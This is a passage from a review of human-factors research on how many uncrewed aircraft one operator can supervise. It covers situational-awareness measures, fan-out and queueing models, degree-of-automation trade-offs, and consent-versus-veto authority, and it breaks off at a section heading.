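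Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) used this freeze-and-ask method with 31 people on a simulated flying task in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*. They stopped the task after intervals of 1.5 to 2.5 minutes and asked 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness, from a bank of 91. A perception question might be whether a fuel pump was on, a comprehension question whether the level in a tank was rising, and a projection question whether the tank would fall below its limit in the next 30 seconds. The average score was 4.87 out of 6 per level, but guessing alone would give about 3.

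Freezing is impractical with real aircraft in the air. It also breaks the operator's concentration and tests memory, since a good operator may not remember a fuel level that is always on the screen.

Live probes are questions asked while the task continues. At Wing, pilots answered three in every ten-minute period. One asked which aircraft in an outer ring of the display was the most erratic, and the other two asked whether they expected the system's status or operability to change in the next few minutes. A pilot who always answered "No" to those two without looking would have been right on ten of the twelve in each hour, so the pilots' overall score of above 92% is weaker evidence of situational awareness than it appears. Most of their wrong answers came during the bad-weather period, when "No" was correct only if the pilot had already paused operations.

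Operators can also rate their own awareness using the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART). On the short form, they rate the demand on their attention (D), the supply of attention they had (S) and their understanding (U), and the awareness score is U − (D − S). Ratings of 6 for understanding, 5 for demand and 4 for supply give a score of 5. SART is quick and can be used after a real flight. But people cannot report what they failed to notice, so an operator who never opened the picture of the life raft might rate their understanding as excellent. The score also overlaps with workload because the formula includes demand.

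Eye tracking can measure situational awareness without asking operators for their opinion. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, told five helicopter pilots in a simulator to look at a named drone and timed how long their eyes took to find it. Pilots who knew where it was looked almost straight at it, while others searched or looked first at a different drone, often one they had just used. The test covers only whether pilots know a drone's location, which is a small part of situational awareness. With so few pilots, the differences in results as the number of drones changed were not statistically significant.

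### Predicting awareness from the body

Smith and colleagues also tried to predict their freeze-and-ask scores from six sensors, which recorded electrical activity and blood flow in the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance. They tested the models on data held back from training, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is about as good as always guessing the average. Their best model with all six sensors reached 0.41 for total awareness, and one with only eye movements and electrical brain activity reached 0.48. In 50 repeats with the scores shuffled, no model did as well as those trained on the real scores, so the signals carry some information.

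Every participant's data appeared in both training and testing, so these figures do not show how well the method would work on a new operator. Each score was also an average over three neighbouring trials, which may make the predictions look better than they are. Smith and colleagues say the method may not yet be useful for intervening during real operations.

### Why the measures disagree

In the busiest condition at Wing, averaging 76 drones in the air, the IMPRINT Pro model predicted a workload of 92, which is overload. The sensor estimate was 29, which is normal, and the pilots' own ratings came to 18, which is underload. Adams and colleagues attribute the high prediction to the modelling tool and a lack of accurate models for this kind of work. The sensor estimates and the ratings may differ because they measure different things. During the field exercise, one commander reported fairly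 high workload while waiting for a mission to begin, when the sensor estimates were low, perhaps because waiting can be tense even when there is nothing to do.

Averaging is another cause, because it hides peaks like the coastal operator's seventh minute. If the score is 30 for six minutes and 80 for one, the average is about 37. A questionnaire may reflect the hard minute if the operator remembers it vividly, but a rating taken in the third minute will miss it.

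Performance can also stay good while workload rises, because people try harder. For example, two operators may both find a life raft even though only one has attention to spare. That difference won't show in their results until another aircraft develops a fault.

An awareness test can show whether a low workload score reflects inattention, but only if an inattentive person would fail it.

### What a study has to report

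Average workload was about 47 for commanders in the field exercise and 29 at Wing. Both figures come from versions of the same algorithm, but they are not directly comparable because visual load was modelled in the field exercise and measured with an eye tracker at Wing.

To compare workload figures from two studies, readers need to know which instrument and version each study used, how the ratings were weighted or rescaled, if at all, and which values the researchers measured and which they filled in. They also need to know when the researchers asked operators for ratings and how many prompts the operators missed. Researchers should report the peak workload, the total time in overload and the longest continuous period of overload along with the average, and explain what threshold they used for overload and how they chose it.

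The figure also needs a measure of performance and an awareness test score, along with the score expected from guessing. Readers need to know how experienced the operators were, what the software did for them, and how many aircraft were actually in the air, since a pilot may be assigned far more aircraft than are flying at once.

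## Models that predict how many aircraft one person can supervise

Trials with real operators are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to calculate in advance how many aircraft one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance, a number they call fan-out. Most of the theory began with ground robots and is based on two lengths of time.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time is how long an operator can leave an aircraft alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore it, which includes working out what is wrong and deciding what to do as well as entering commands. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a relation that is usually written like this:

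Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

With a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds, fan-out is 120/20 + 1, or 7. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain why one is added. While the first aircraft flies alone for 120 seconds, the operator can attend to six others for 20 seconds each, making seven in total.

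Each aircraft needs the operator's attention for 20 seconds out of every 140, so seven aircraft take up all of the operator's time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the operator should supervise at most four aircraft, which take up 57% of the operator's time, because a fifth would raise the figure to 71%.

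Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the idea in 2004 with races in which groups of eight people competed for cash prizes to find ten targets in a simulated maze. Each person had 18 robots, deliberately too many, and the researchers measured fan-out as the average number of active robots. They also replaced neglect time with "activity time", how long a robot keeps making progress after a command. Neglect times measured without a user had turned out too long, because people often redirected a robot before it got stuck, or did not trust it to solve a problem alone.

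Robots that could plan a way around obstacles stayed active about 3.3 times as long as the simplest robots, and fan-out rose from 1.5 for the simplest robots to 5.1 for the planning robots. Dividing activity time by fan-out gave nearly the same interaction time for every type of robot, as the theory predicts when the controls are identical. In a maze with fewer obstacles, fan-out for the planning robots rose to 9.1.

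The equation worked less well when Olsen and Wood changed the robots' speed. Slowing one type to a fifth of its top speed raised fan-out from 1.6 to 4.4, but the calculated interaction time also rose by about 40%. They attribute the longer interaction time to monitoring more robots and switching between them. Interaction time therefore depends partly on the number of robots, although it is a constant in the equation. An operator can leave slower robots alone for longer, but they also take longer to finish the search, so a high fan-out is not always useful.

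### Adding the time aircraft spend waiting

The basic equation assumes that the operator attends to each aircraft as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell identified three reasons why an aircraft may have to wait:

- The operator is working out what to do about it.
- The operator is busy with another aircraft, so it waits in a queue.
- The operator has lost situational awareness and has not noticed the problem.

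They counted the time spent working out a solution as part of interaction time and added the other two:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

| Case | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 120 s | 20 s | 0 s | 7 |
| Some waiting | 120 s | 20 s | 20 s | 4 |
| Better autonomy, longer waiting | 240 s | 20 s | 60 s | 4 |

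In the last case, better software doubles the neglect time, but the operator loses track of the aircraft and needs longer to rebuild awareness. The combined interaction and waiting time also doubles, from 40 to 80 seconds, so capacity stays at four aircraft. Better autonomy raises capacity only if neglect time grows by a larger proportion than this combined time, and the equation cannot predict whether it will. The 60 seconds is an assumption for this example, and researchers would have to measure the real figure.

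Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times with 12 people, most of whom had military or piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences, using one of four versions of a scheduling aid. The simplest version was a table of text, while the most automated armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds (management by exception). Aircraft waited an average of 82 seconds during an interaction, 35 seconds in a queue and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed a problem. Including these waits reduced the predicted number of aircraft one person could supervise by 36% with the most automated aid and by as much as 67% with the others.

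The waits did not steadily lengthen or shorten as automation increased. One version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. In the harder session, they took significantly longer to notice problems than users of the most automated version.

These figures come from only three people per version. The researchers inferred lost awareness from inactivity, so someone thinking about a problem without touching the mouse could have been counted as unaware of it. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, which shortens neglect time but does not make people think faster.

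### Aircraft in a queue

The revised equation takes waiting time as an input, even though waiting time depends on the number of aircraft. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can model that dependence. In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis describe the operator as a server and the robots that need help as jobs in the queue.

In the simplest version, requests arrive at random and vary in how long they take to handle. If the operator is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average number of aircraft in the queue, including the one receiving attention, is ρ ÷ (1 − ρ). *On Coordinated Drone-Courier Logistics for Intra-city Express Services* (2025) applies the same formula to drones waiting at their stations. The average wait before the operator starts on an aircraft is the average number in the queue multiplied by the average interaction time, which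 is 20 seconds in the table.

| Operator busy | Aircraft in the queue | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20 seconds |
| 70% | 2.3 | 47 seconds |
| 80% | 4 | 80 seconds |
| 90% | 9 | 3 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 6 minutes 20 seconds |
| 99% | 99 | 33 minutes |

The wait grows so steeply because an operator can clear a backlog only in spare time. Going from 90% to 95% busy cuts that spare time from six seconds a minute to three, so the wait doubles.

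The queue for a small team of aircraft cannot grow endlessly, because an aircraft that is already waiting makes no new requests. If neglect and interaction times are random and average 120 and 20 seconds, the standard queueing formulas for a fixed number of aircraft give average waits of 11 seconds with four aircraft, 32 with seven and 69 with ten. In the revised equation, a 32-second wait gives a fan-out of about three, so seven aircraft are too many. The 11-second wait with four aircraft gives a fan-out of nearly five. Four is the largest team size that does not exceed the fan-out calculated from its own average wait.

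Simultaneous problems can cause long waits even when the operator can manage the average workload. Suppose seven aircraft each need 20 seconds of attention every 140 seconds. If their requests are evenly spaced, none waits. If all seven need help at once, the last waits two minutes and the average wait is one minute, although the operator does the same amount of work. Fog or a jammed navigation signal could affect a whole team at once. Kaminka and Elmaliach point out in *Single Operator, Multiple Robots* that when robots work closely together, one failure can also lead several of them to request help.

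The order in which the operator takes requests also affects waiting time. If one problem needs 10 seconds and another needs 60, taking the short one first gives an average wait of 5 seconds, compared with 30 the other way round. When Sycara and Lewis tested this with simulated search-and-rescue robots, directing operators to the shortest job gave better results on several measures than showing requests in order of arrival. But the rule ignores urgency, so an aircraft that is low on fuel could wait behind several trivial requests.

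A busy operator may also be slower to notice the next problem. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, found that waits caused by poorly directed attention were longer when operators were busier. Adding this relationship to a computer simulation of the operator made its predictions more accurate, including for teams with a different make-up.

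### How command effort grows

Sycara and Lewis classify tasks by how the operator's effort grows with the number of aircraft, borrowing a method that computer scientists use to compare programs.

Some commands take the same effort for any number of aircraft. The operator on the coast draws one search area whether four aircraft or forty will divide it. This works only if the aircraft can coordinate by themselves. Sycara and Lewis note that designers usually have to fix the behaviour of such groups in advance, which makes it hard for an operator to change what the aircraft do.

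The operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of aircraft when each needs separate attention, for example to set waypoints or approve targets. The fan-out equations describe this case. A second operator can take half of the aircraft, because the work on one does not depend on the others.

Effort can grow faster than the number of aircraft when the operator has to coordinate their actions. Sycara and Lewis give the example of timing several aircraft to attack together. Delaying one means adjusting the others, which may then affect the first. Four aircraft form six pairs that could conflict and eight form 28, though not every pair will need the operator's attention.

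ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a study by a university alliance for the US Federal Aviation Administration, modeled one person supervising up to 100 delivery drones with independent jobs, but no more than 11 aircraft working together to light controlled fires along a ridge. These team sizes were chosen for modeling, and the study did not establish them as safe limits.

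One mission can involve all three patterns. The coastal operator draws one search area, opens pictures from each aircraft, and coordinates two aircraft when a third fails. Adding aircraft doesn't change the work of drawing the search area, but it makes the other two tasks harder.

### A logarithmic model of workload

The task-modelling program IMPRINT Pro adds the same amount of workload for every new aircraft. In their study of Wing's delivery pilots, Adams and colleagues considered this unrealistic, because those pilots mostly watch the aircraft and the airspace and rarely manage drones one by one. People can scan a display efficiently, so the researchers assumed that each extra aircraft adds less workload than the one before:

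w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here w is the workload, a is the workload of monitoring one aircraft, n is the number of aircraft, ln is the natural logarithm, and r sets how quickly workload grows. Adams and colleagues set r at 0.5. Workload is then 2.70a with 30 aircraft and 3.25a with 90, an increase of about 20%. In a linear model, where workload is a × n, going from 30 to 90 aircraft raises workload by 200%.

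Adams and colleagues based the value of r on earlier projects, including the ASSURE study, and did not measure it in Wing's pilots. The exact value matters less than the choice of a logarithm. Going from 30 to 90 aircraft raises predicted workload by 8% if r is 0.1 and by 25% if r is 1, and the increase cannot exceed 32% for any value of r. The formula is therefore not evidence that workload grows slowly, because it assumes this.

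The formula also covers only monitoring, so the researchers modelled unexpected events separately. With about 30 drones in the air, their full model predicted a workload of 65 to 68 in routine periods, 82 when a crewed aircraft came near, and 102 when two did. It predicted 80 to 83 for routine periods with about 76 drones, so one encounter added about as much predicted workload as 46 extra drones. The model's predictions were far above the sensor estimates described earlier.

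### Where the assumptions fail

Crandall and colleagues define robots as independent if none can do another's job and none affects another's performance. The coastal aircraft meet neither condition, because when one drops out, the software gives its stretch to its neighbours. A fault in one aircraft then creates work on two others.

The basic equation also assumes that all aircraft are alike. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues check whether the operator can leave each robot alone for long enough to deal with the rest. Suppose two aircraft have neglect times of 120 seconds, a third has only 15, and each needs 20 seconds of interaction. The average neglect time is 85 seconds, which gives a fan-out of about five. But the operator can't keep up with even these three, because the third aircraft needs help again before the operator can finish with either of the others. Olsen and Goodrich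 add that switching between different types of robot takes extra effort, because the operator has to recall what each one can do.

Interaction times vary widely and are hard to know in advance. In the experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, the wait during an interaction averaged 82 seconds, with a standard deviation of 58. The predicted fleet size also depends on how often each aircraft needs attention. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for drone pilots, estimated that each drone would need attention about every 263 seconds, because it had to be relaunched after charging, had a navigation fault or needed a new route. The study calculated a best fleet size of about 10 and tested 5, 10 and 15 drones. If navigation faults were twice as common and the average interaction time stayed the same, the calculation would give 8.

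Standard fan-out models also leave out fatigue and what the operator has just been doing. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of people remotely assisting automated road vehicles, found that they could handle several requests at once within limits, but the participants were alert and rested. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of drones in which one disappeared, then reported its colour and rated their workload. They tended to rate their workload higher after a small reduction in the number of drones than after no change, and the same or lower after a small increase. These differences faded with larger changes. The effects were modest and participants only watched the drones, but the results suggest that the same number of aircraft can feel like more or less work depending on what came before.

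### Why no single ratio follows

A fan-out figure depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Crandall and colleagues note that a higher standard shortens neglect time, which lowers fan-out even if the aircraft and the operator stay the same. Sycara and Lewis cite experiments in which performance per robot fell gradually as teams grew, with no sudden drop at the fan-out limit. Someone therefore has to decide how much decline is acceptable, and a parcel company and a search service may reasonably choose differently.

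Fan-out also depends on the environment and the display. In Olsen and Wood's races, fan-out for the planning robots was 5.1 in the standard maze, 9.1 with fewer obstacles, and 4.0 when a smaller display forced people to scroll. Some tasks may have no clear limit. *Fan-out* described a plateau beyond which extra robots stop improving results, but *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports no such plateau for some tasks.

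There is also little real-flight data to put into the equations. ASSURE reviewed about 100 papers on supervising multiple aircraft and found no field studies of missions like those planned for actual operations. Most of the experiments used simulations, and their participants generally had no pilot certificate or aviation experience.

The number of aircraft one person can supervise also depends on how operators share work. Morgansen (2012) modelled several operators who take requests from one shared queue, so that each aircraft goes to whoever is free. The model predicted up to 50% more vehicles per operator than when each operator has a separate queue. An operator in a shared control room could therefore supervise more aircraft than one working alone, even with the same aircraft, software and weather.

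## Laboratory experiments that raise the level of automation

In a laboratory, researchers can change how much the software does while keeping the aircraft, the mission and the rest of the display the same. If they also assign participants to the versions at random, any clear difference between the groups probably comes from the automation. The comparison of existing simulations described earlier could not isolate the effect of automation, because the number of vehicles rose along with it.

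### An autopilot and an alarm

Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003), in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, tested two simple kinds of help on 36 student pilots at the University of Illinois. The simulated army reconnaissance mission had ten legs. On each leg, the pilots flew to a set of coordinates, inspected a building there through the camera and reported what stood around it. On the way, they searched the ground for a camouflaged bunker and watched four gauges for faults.

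One group of 12 pilots steered with a joystick and read all information from the screen. A second group also steered by hand, but heard spoken instructions and an alarm when a gauge went out of range. The third group typed in the coordinates and let an autopilot steer. Every pilot flew one mission with one aircraft and another with two, using a separate monitor for each aircraft.

| | No help | Speech and alarms | Autopilot |
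|---|---|---|---|
| Bunkers found, one aircraft | 57% | 45% | 92% |
| Bunkers found, two aircraft | 40% | 28% | 79% |
| Faults noticed, one aircraft | 85% | 92% | 93% |
| Faults noticed, two aircraft | 73% | 98% | 83% |
| Time to notice a fault, one aircraft | 7.2 s | 3.6 s | 8.3 s |
| Time to notice a fault, two aircraft | 10.9 s | 3.9 s | 11.2 s |

The autopilot group found far more bunkers, although the autopilot did not search for them. This was partly because pilots who steered by hand drifted off course, so roughly three bunkers in ten never came into the camera's view. The autopilot also freed some of the pilots' attention, which they used to search. With two aircraft, the autopilot group found 79% of the bunkers that came into view, compared with 52% for pilots without help.

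The alarm roughly halved the time pilots took to notice a fault, and adding a second aircraft barely slowed them down. The alarm did not help them find bunkers. The table shows lower figures for the group with the alarm, but the difference is not statistically significant. An alarm mostly improves the one task it covers, whereas automating the steering can improve several other tasks.

In an earlier experiment by Wickens and Dixon, pilots absorbed in a camera picture often failed to react to alarms. That problem largely disappeared this time, and Wickens and colleagues attribute this to the small cash prizes they added for good performance. If they are right, the pilots in the earlier experiment had partly chosen to ignore the alarms. This explanation is less secure than the results in the table because it relies on comparing two separate experiments.

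Wickens and colleagues give "only a very qualified 'yes'" to the question of whether one person could control two aircraft, because search performance suffered even with an essentially perfect autopilot. They expected substantial problems with a less reliable one.

Automating more of one task can also slow an operator's responses on another. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested pilots in simulated flights, where they did the tracking and monitoring by hand while a computer helped with targeting. In one version, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot released the weapon. In the other, the computer also released the weapon. Pilots tracked better with either version than without the computer's help, but they responded faster on the monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release the weapon.

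### Advice that took up the operator's attention

Automated recommendations give the operator something new to read and judge, unlike an autopilot, which removes a task. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, reports the performance results of the four-aircraft experiment that supplied the waiting times in the previous section. Besides the plain table and the version with automatic firing, the experiment tested two intermediate levels of automation. Both used coloured timelines, and one also forecast busy periods and recommended changes. All participants used the same navigation software.

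Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. In the easier session, the four groups scored about the same. In the harder one, the group that received recommendations scored significantly lower than each of the other groups, including the group with only a table.

The trouble came from a button that asked headquarters to postpone a strike. Headquarters would almost certainly agree to a request made 15 minutes ahead and would always refuse one made at the last moment. But the software's forecasts were less reliable further ahead. A busy period forecast for the next 5 minutes was very likely to happen, while one forecast for 10 to 15 minutes ahead was much less likely, and the display did not show the difference. Under pressure, operators treated all the forecasts as equally certain and kept requesting delays to smooth out busy periods that might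 never come. Every request added to their work. The software also analyzed only one conflict at a time, so an operator who followed its advice could create another conflict later.

The group with automatic firing had less to do and scored highest on questions about the current situation, though the difference between groups was only marginally significant. It also destroyed more wrong targets than the two groups with intermediate levels of automation. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that these operators had become complacent and stopped checking the software against the latest orders. The evidence for this is weak, because participants destroyed only eight wrong targets in the whole experiment and the differences between groups were not significant. The group with the plain table also destroyed more wrong targets than the intermediate groups, even though it had no automation to rely on.

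Each group had three people, so one unusual participant could shift a result. Cummings and Mitchell describe two overloaded operators to show how much individuals differed. One concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. The other tried to keep up with all four aircraft, took nearly five minutes to notice that one was circling, and missed six targets.

### Why taller trees fall harder

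Researchers combine experiments as different as these by using a common scale, "degree of automation", which rises when a machine does more of one stage of a task or takes over a later stage. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* gives the example of an alarm that identifies the problem, which has a higher degree of automation than a general warning light but a lower one than a system that also advises what to do.

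By 2014, a meta-analysis had combined the results of 18 experiments from aviation, process control and other fields, including the one by Cummings and Mitchell. It found that more automation goes with better results while the machine works and worse results when it stops working. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, call this pattern the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall harder.

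Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used rankings. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions by degree of automation and by outcome, giving tied ranks to outcomes that did not differ significantly. They then calculated a score for how well the two rankings matched. A score of +1 means the outcome always rose with automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means there was no consistent relation.

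| Outcome | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The result in the first line is the most certain. The averages for workload and awareness combine results that differed considerably between experiments. With more automation, operators reported less workload in six experiments, more in two and no difference in four. Awareness fell in five, rose in two and did not change in four. Some of the awareness results were indirect, because the researchers counted certain mistakes, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness.

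The trade-off looked much steeper in the six experiments that compared software that helps people understand a situation with software that helps them choose what to do. The score was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, but judging from the published scores, the second figure appears to come from only two experiments.

A plausible reason for a drop at that point is that the operator may not have been keeping track of the aircraft. To decide which coastal aircraft takes over the river mouth, an operator must first check each one's position, fuel and current task. If the planning software makes the choice, the operator can skip these checks. When the software then crashes, the operator has to do them all at once while the aircraft are still flying. Researchers call this being "out of the loop".

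The meta-analysis found no medium level of automation that gives most of the benefit without the harm, although some earlier work had pointed to one. Its results suggest that people should stay involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they might have to take over.

### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Students were the participants in all but four of the 18 experiments. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scale power plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures either by hand or with software that did progressively more of the work. Their situational awareness rose with automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning found neither the expected drop in workload nor the expected harm to performance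 when something failed.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test, chiefly because a valve in the plant had failed to close while the software helping the crew kept working. This is like testing how much the operator on the coast depends on route-planning software by giving one of the aircraft engine trouble, which good software might well help the operator handle. To find out what happens when the software fails, researchers have to take it away or make it give wrong advice.

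They also objected to the awareness measure, in which crews said which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off with performance during failures. With eight crews in each condition, it may also have been too small to detect a real difference in how they handled failures. The crews themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, a result that Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted because performance did not change.

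In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion. In an earlier critique, they had also doubted whether the meta-analysis's ranking method could support any conclusions about performance, workload or awareness. The method has an obvious weakness because it treats a tiny but statistically significant difference the same as a huge one.

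Because the objection about the valve is strong, the nuclear study does not refute the lumberjack effect. But the objection does not show that the effect holds for experts. One of the 18 experiments tested professional air traffic controllers and found no relation between automation and any of the six outcomes in the meta-analysis. Wickens and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effect holds in real work settings.

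In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson used three aviation incidents to argue that researchers define automation failure too narrowly. Most experiments stage a sudden, unexplained loss of the automation. In real accidents, the automation has sometimes worked as its designers intended, but on bad information. For example, if a faulty sensor on aircraft 3 reports low oil pressure, the planning software will send a healthy aircraft home and replan the search without it. The new plan looks sensible, and the operator has no sign that anything is wrong. An experiment in which the screen goes blank tests a different skill, because the operator knows that the software has stopped.

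Recent work has not settled the dispute. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) defends the field against criticisms, including the claim that awareness scores correlate poorly with performance. If the critics are right, a fall in those scores is a weaker warning than the meta-analysis implies. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke apply the older concern to AI advice. They argue that such systems often replace a person's analysis when the designers meant to support it, which can turn the decision-maker into a passive supervisor. This would place the danger earlier than the meta-analysis did, at the stage where people work out what is going on.

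### Students, short sessions and expected failures

Students or other novices can stand in for experts on some tasks, provided that someone checks the findings with experts. Researchers for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, ran three large experiments in which novices did common control-room tasks, then a fourth with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. The NRC's report treats the fourth as further support for the earlier findings. Few of the experiments on uncrewed aircraft have had such a check.

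A realistic failure rate is harder to reproduce. An hour-long session is too short to wait for a rare failure, so most experiments include several. Participants often miss the first failure and then catch more of the later ones because they have learned that the software is fallible. The average detection rate over five failures in an hour may therefore overestimate how well an operator would detect a failure that happens once a year. Some participants also expect failures from the start because they know they are in an experiment.

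Short sessions also make it difficult to study the loss of skill, in which an operator knows where the aircraft are but can no longer plan good routes for them by hand. This loss may take months of disuse, and participants who learned the task that morning have little skill to lose. Loss of awareness can happen within minutes, when an operator no longer knows where the aircraft are, but the operator can recover by looking. The results for performance after a failure therefore reflect loss of awareness more than loss of skill, and could underestimate the harm to people who have relied on the software for years.

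Participants also have to use whatever automation the researcher gives them, whereas operators at work can sometimes turn it off. In *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked ten people with drone experience how much of each of the five stages of a parcel delivery they would want automated, from 0 (all manual) to 100 (all automatic). The averages ranged from 66 for the delivery itself to 84 for the flight out and the return. People who trusted automation more wanted more of it in three stages, while workload ratings did not predict preferences in any stage. The study was small and participants only watched videos, but the result suggests that operators may refuse automation they do not trust, even if it would lower their workload.

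### When there is too little to do

The experiments with four aircraft kept people busy with a stream of unexpected events, but highly automated work often has long periods when the operator doesn't need to do anything. In the MIT thesis *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (2010), Christin Hart studied prolonged low workload in people who used an automated planner to supervise a network of uncrewed vehicles on a mission to find, track and destroy targets.

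In a 2013 study, Cummings and colleagues examined boredom and distraction on long missions. Their participants were distracted for much of the time. Some of the best performers were also distracted for long periods, but they did well because they returned to the screen often enough to help the planner when necessary.

A made-up example shows why the timing matters. Suppose the software on the coast needs the operator for 30 seconds every 20 minutes. The operator is busy 2.5% of the time and will report a low workload on any questionnaire. If the operator looks at the map only once every five minutes, a problem that sets off no alarm will go unnoticed for two and a half minutes on average. An aircraft flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about four kilometres in that time. An operator who looks every 30 seconds would notice the same problem after 15 seconds on average, and might give the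 same workload rating.

Low workload therefore does not guarantee safety. Alarms helped the student pilots, but they only help with faults that a sensor can recognise, such as a gauge going out of range, and not with an unopened picture of a life raft.

Giving people some of the work back may help more. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Parasuraman and others in which participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines. Some took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. After the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its errors than participants who had left it on throughout.

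## Who decides: experiments on dividing authority between operator and software

Designers must decide who has the final say as well as who does the work. An operator may approve every plan, approve only the goals, or choose only the point at which the software takes over. Researchers have tested these arrangements on different simulators with different workload measures, so the scores are comparable only within each experiment.

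### Approval or veto

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception in a simulated hunt for targets with up to four aircraft. They also varied how reliable the software's advice was. Management by consent gave better results than management by exception and had clear performance advantages over manual control. The three did not rank consistently on workload, because the effect of automation depended on the number of aircraft and the reliability of the advice. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) cites a 2004 follow-up by Ruff and colleagues in which operators reported more workload with autonomous operation than with manual control.

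Consent and exception differ most when the operator does nothing or answers late. In a made-up example, an operator looks at the planning window at random moments, every 40 seconds on average, and needs 10 seconds to read a plan. If the operator has 30 seconds to veto a plan, they must look within the first 20 seconds to finish reading it in time. The chance that the plan takes effect before they finish is e^(−20/40), or 61%. Allowing 60 seconds cuts that to 29%. Under consent, a conscientious operator reads every plan before it takes effect, but each plan waits 50 seconds on average.

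If the time to veto a plan runs out, the log looks the same whether the operator agreed with the plan, was still reading it or was on the radio to the coastguard. An approval at least shows that someone clicked, but not that they read the plan first.

Whether the software should wait for the operator's approval depends on how much harm a delay would cause. An aircraft losing oil pressure should turn for home even if nobody answers. Releasing a weapon can't be undone, so that action should wait for approval. Evidence on errors is limited because operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment destroyed too few wrong targets to show which arrangement leads to fewer mistakes.

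### Guiding aircraft that share out their own tasks

Approving every detail of a plan takes time, so researchers at MIT tried giving the operator authority over goals alone. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes a system in which the operator approves a list of tasks without assigning them to vehicles. The vehicles divide the list among themselves using the bundle algorithm, and can later swap tasks without the operator's approval. Software handles refuelling on its own, but the operator must approve every weapon launch.

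When the software finds a better plan, a button turns green and flashes. The operator can then open a screen that shows the current and proposed schedules as shapes, with more colour for a better plan. A third shape shows the operator's own version. To change a plan, the operator drags a task into it, and the software tries to fit the task in. If there is not enough time or fuel, the task pops back out.

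In the experiment, each of 31 people controlled two search drones, an uncrewed boat and an armed drone, all simulated. They had to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. In three ten-minute sessions, the software prompted them to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Only nine consistently responded to the prompts as instructed, and they changed about 30% of the plans they were offered. The researchers compared these nine with a single operator who accepted every plan, usually within half a second, and never added a search.

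The nine people found between 20% and 50% more targets than the obedient operator at every prompting interval. They also covered up to 30% more area at the two shorter intervals, but not at the longest. People can steer the search towards distant areas that the software neglects because it plans only four waypoints ahead. The nine people made no measurable difference to tracking or to the number of hostile targets destroyed, tasks in which the software mostly had to follow clear rules or calculate quickly.

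The comparison overstates what a typical operator would add, because the researchers chose the nine partly for performing significantly better than the other 22. The obedient operator also gave up both changing plans and adding searches, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the power to reject a plan. Some of it probably came from telling the vehicles where to look.

### How often to ask for a decision

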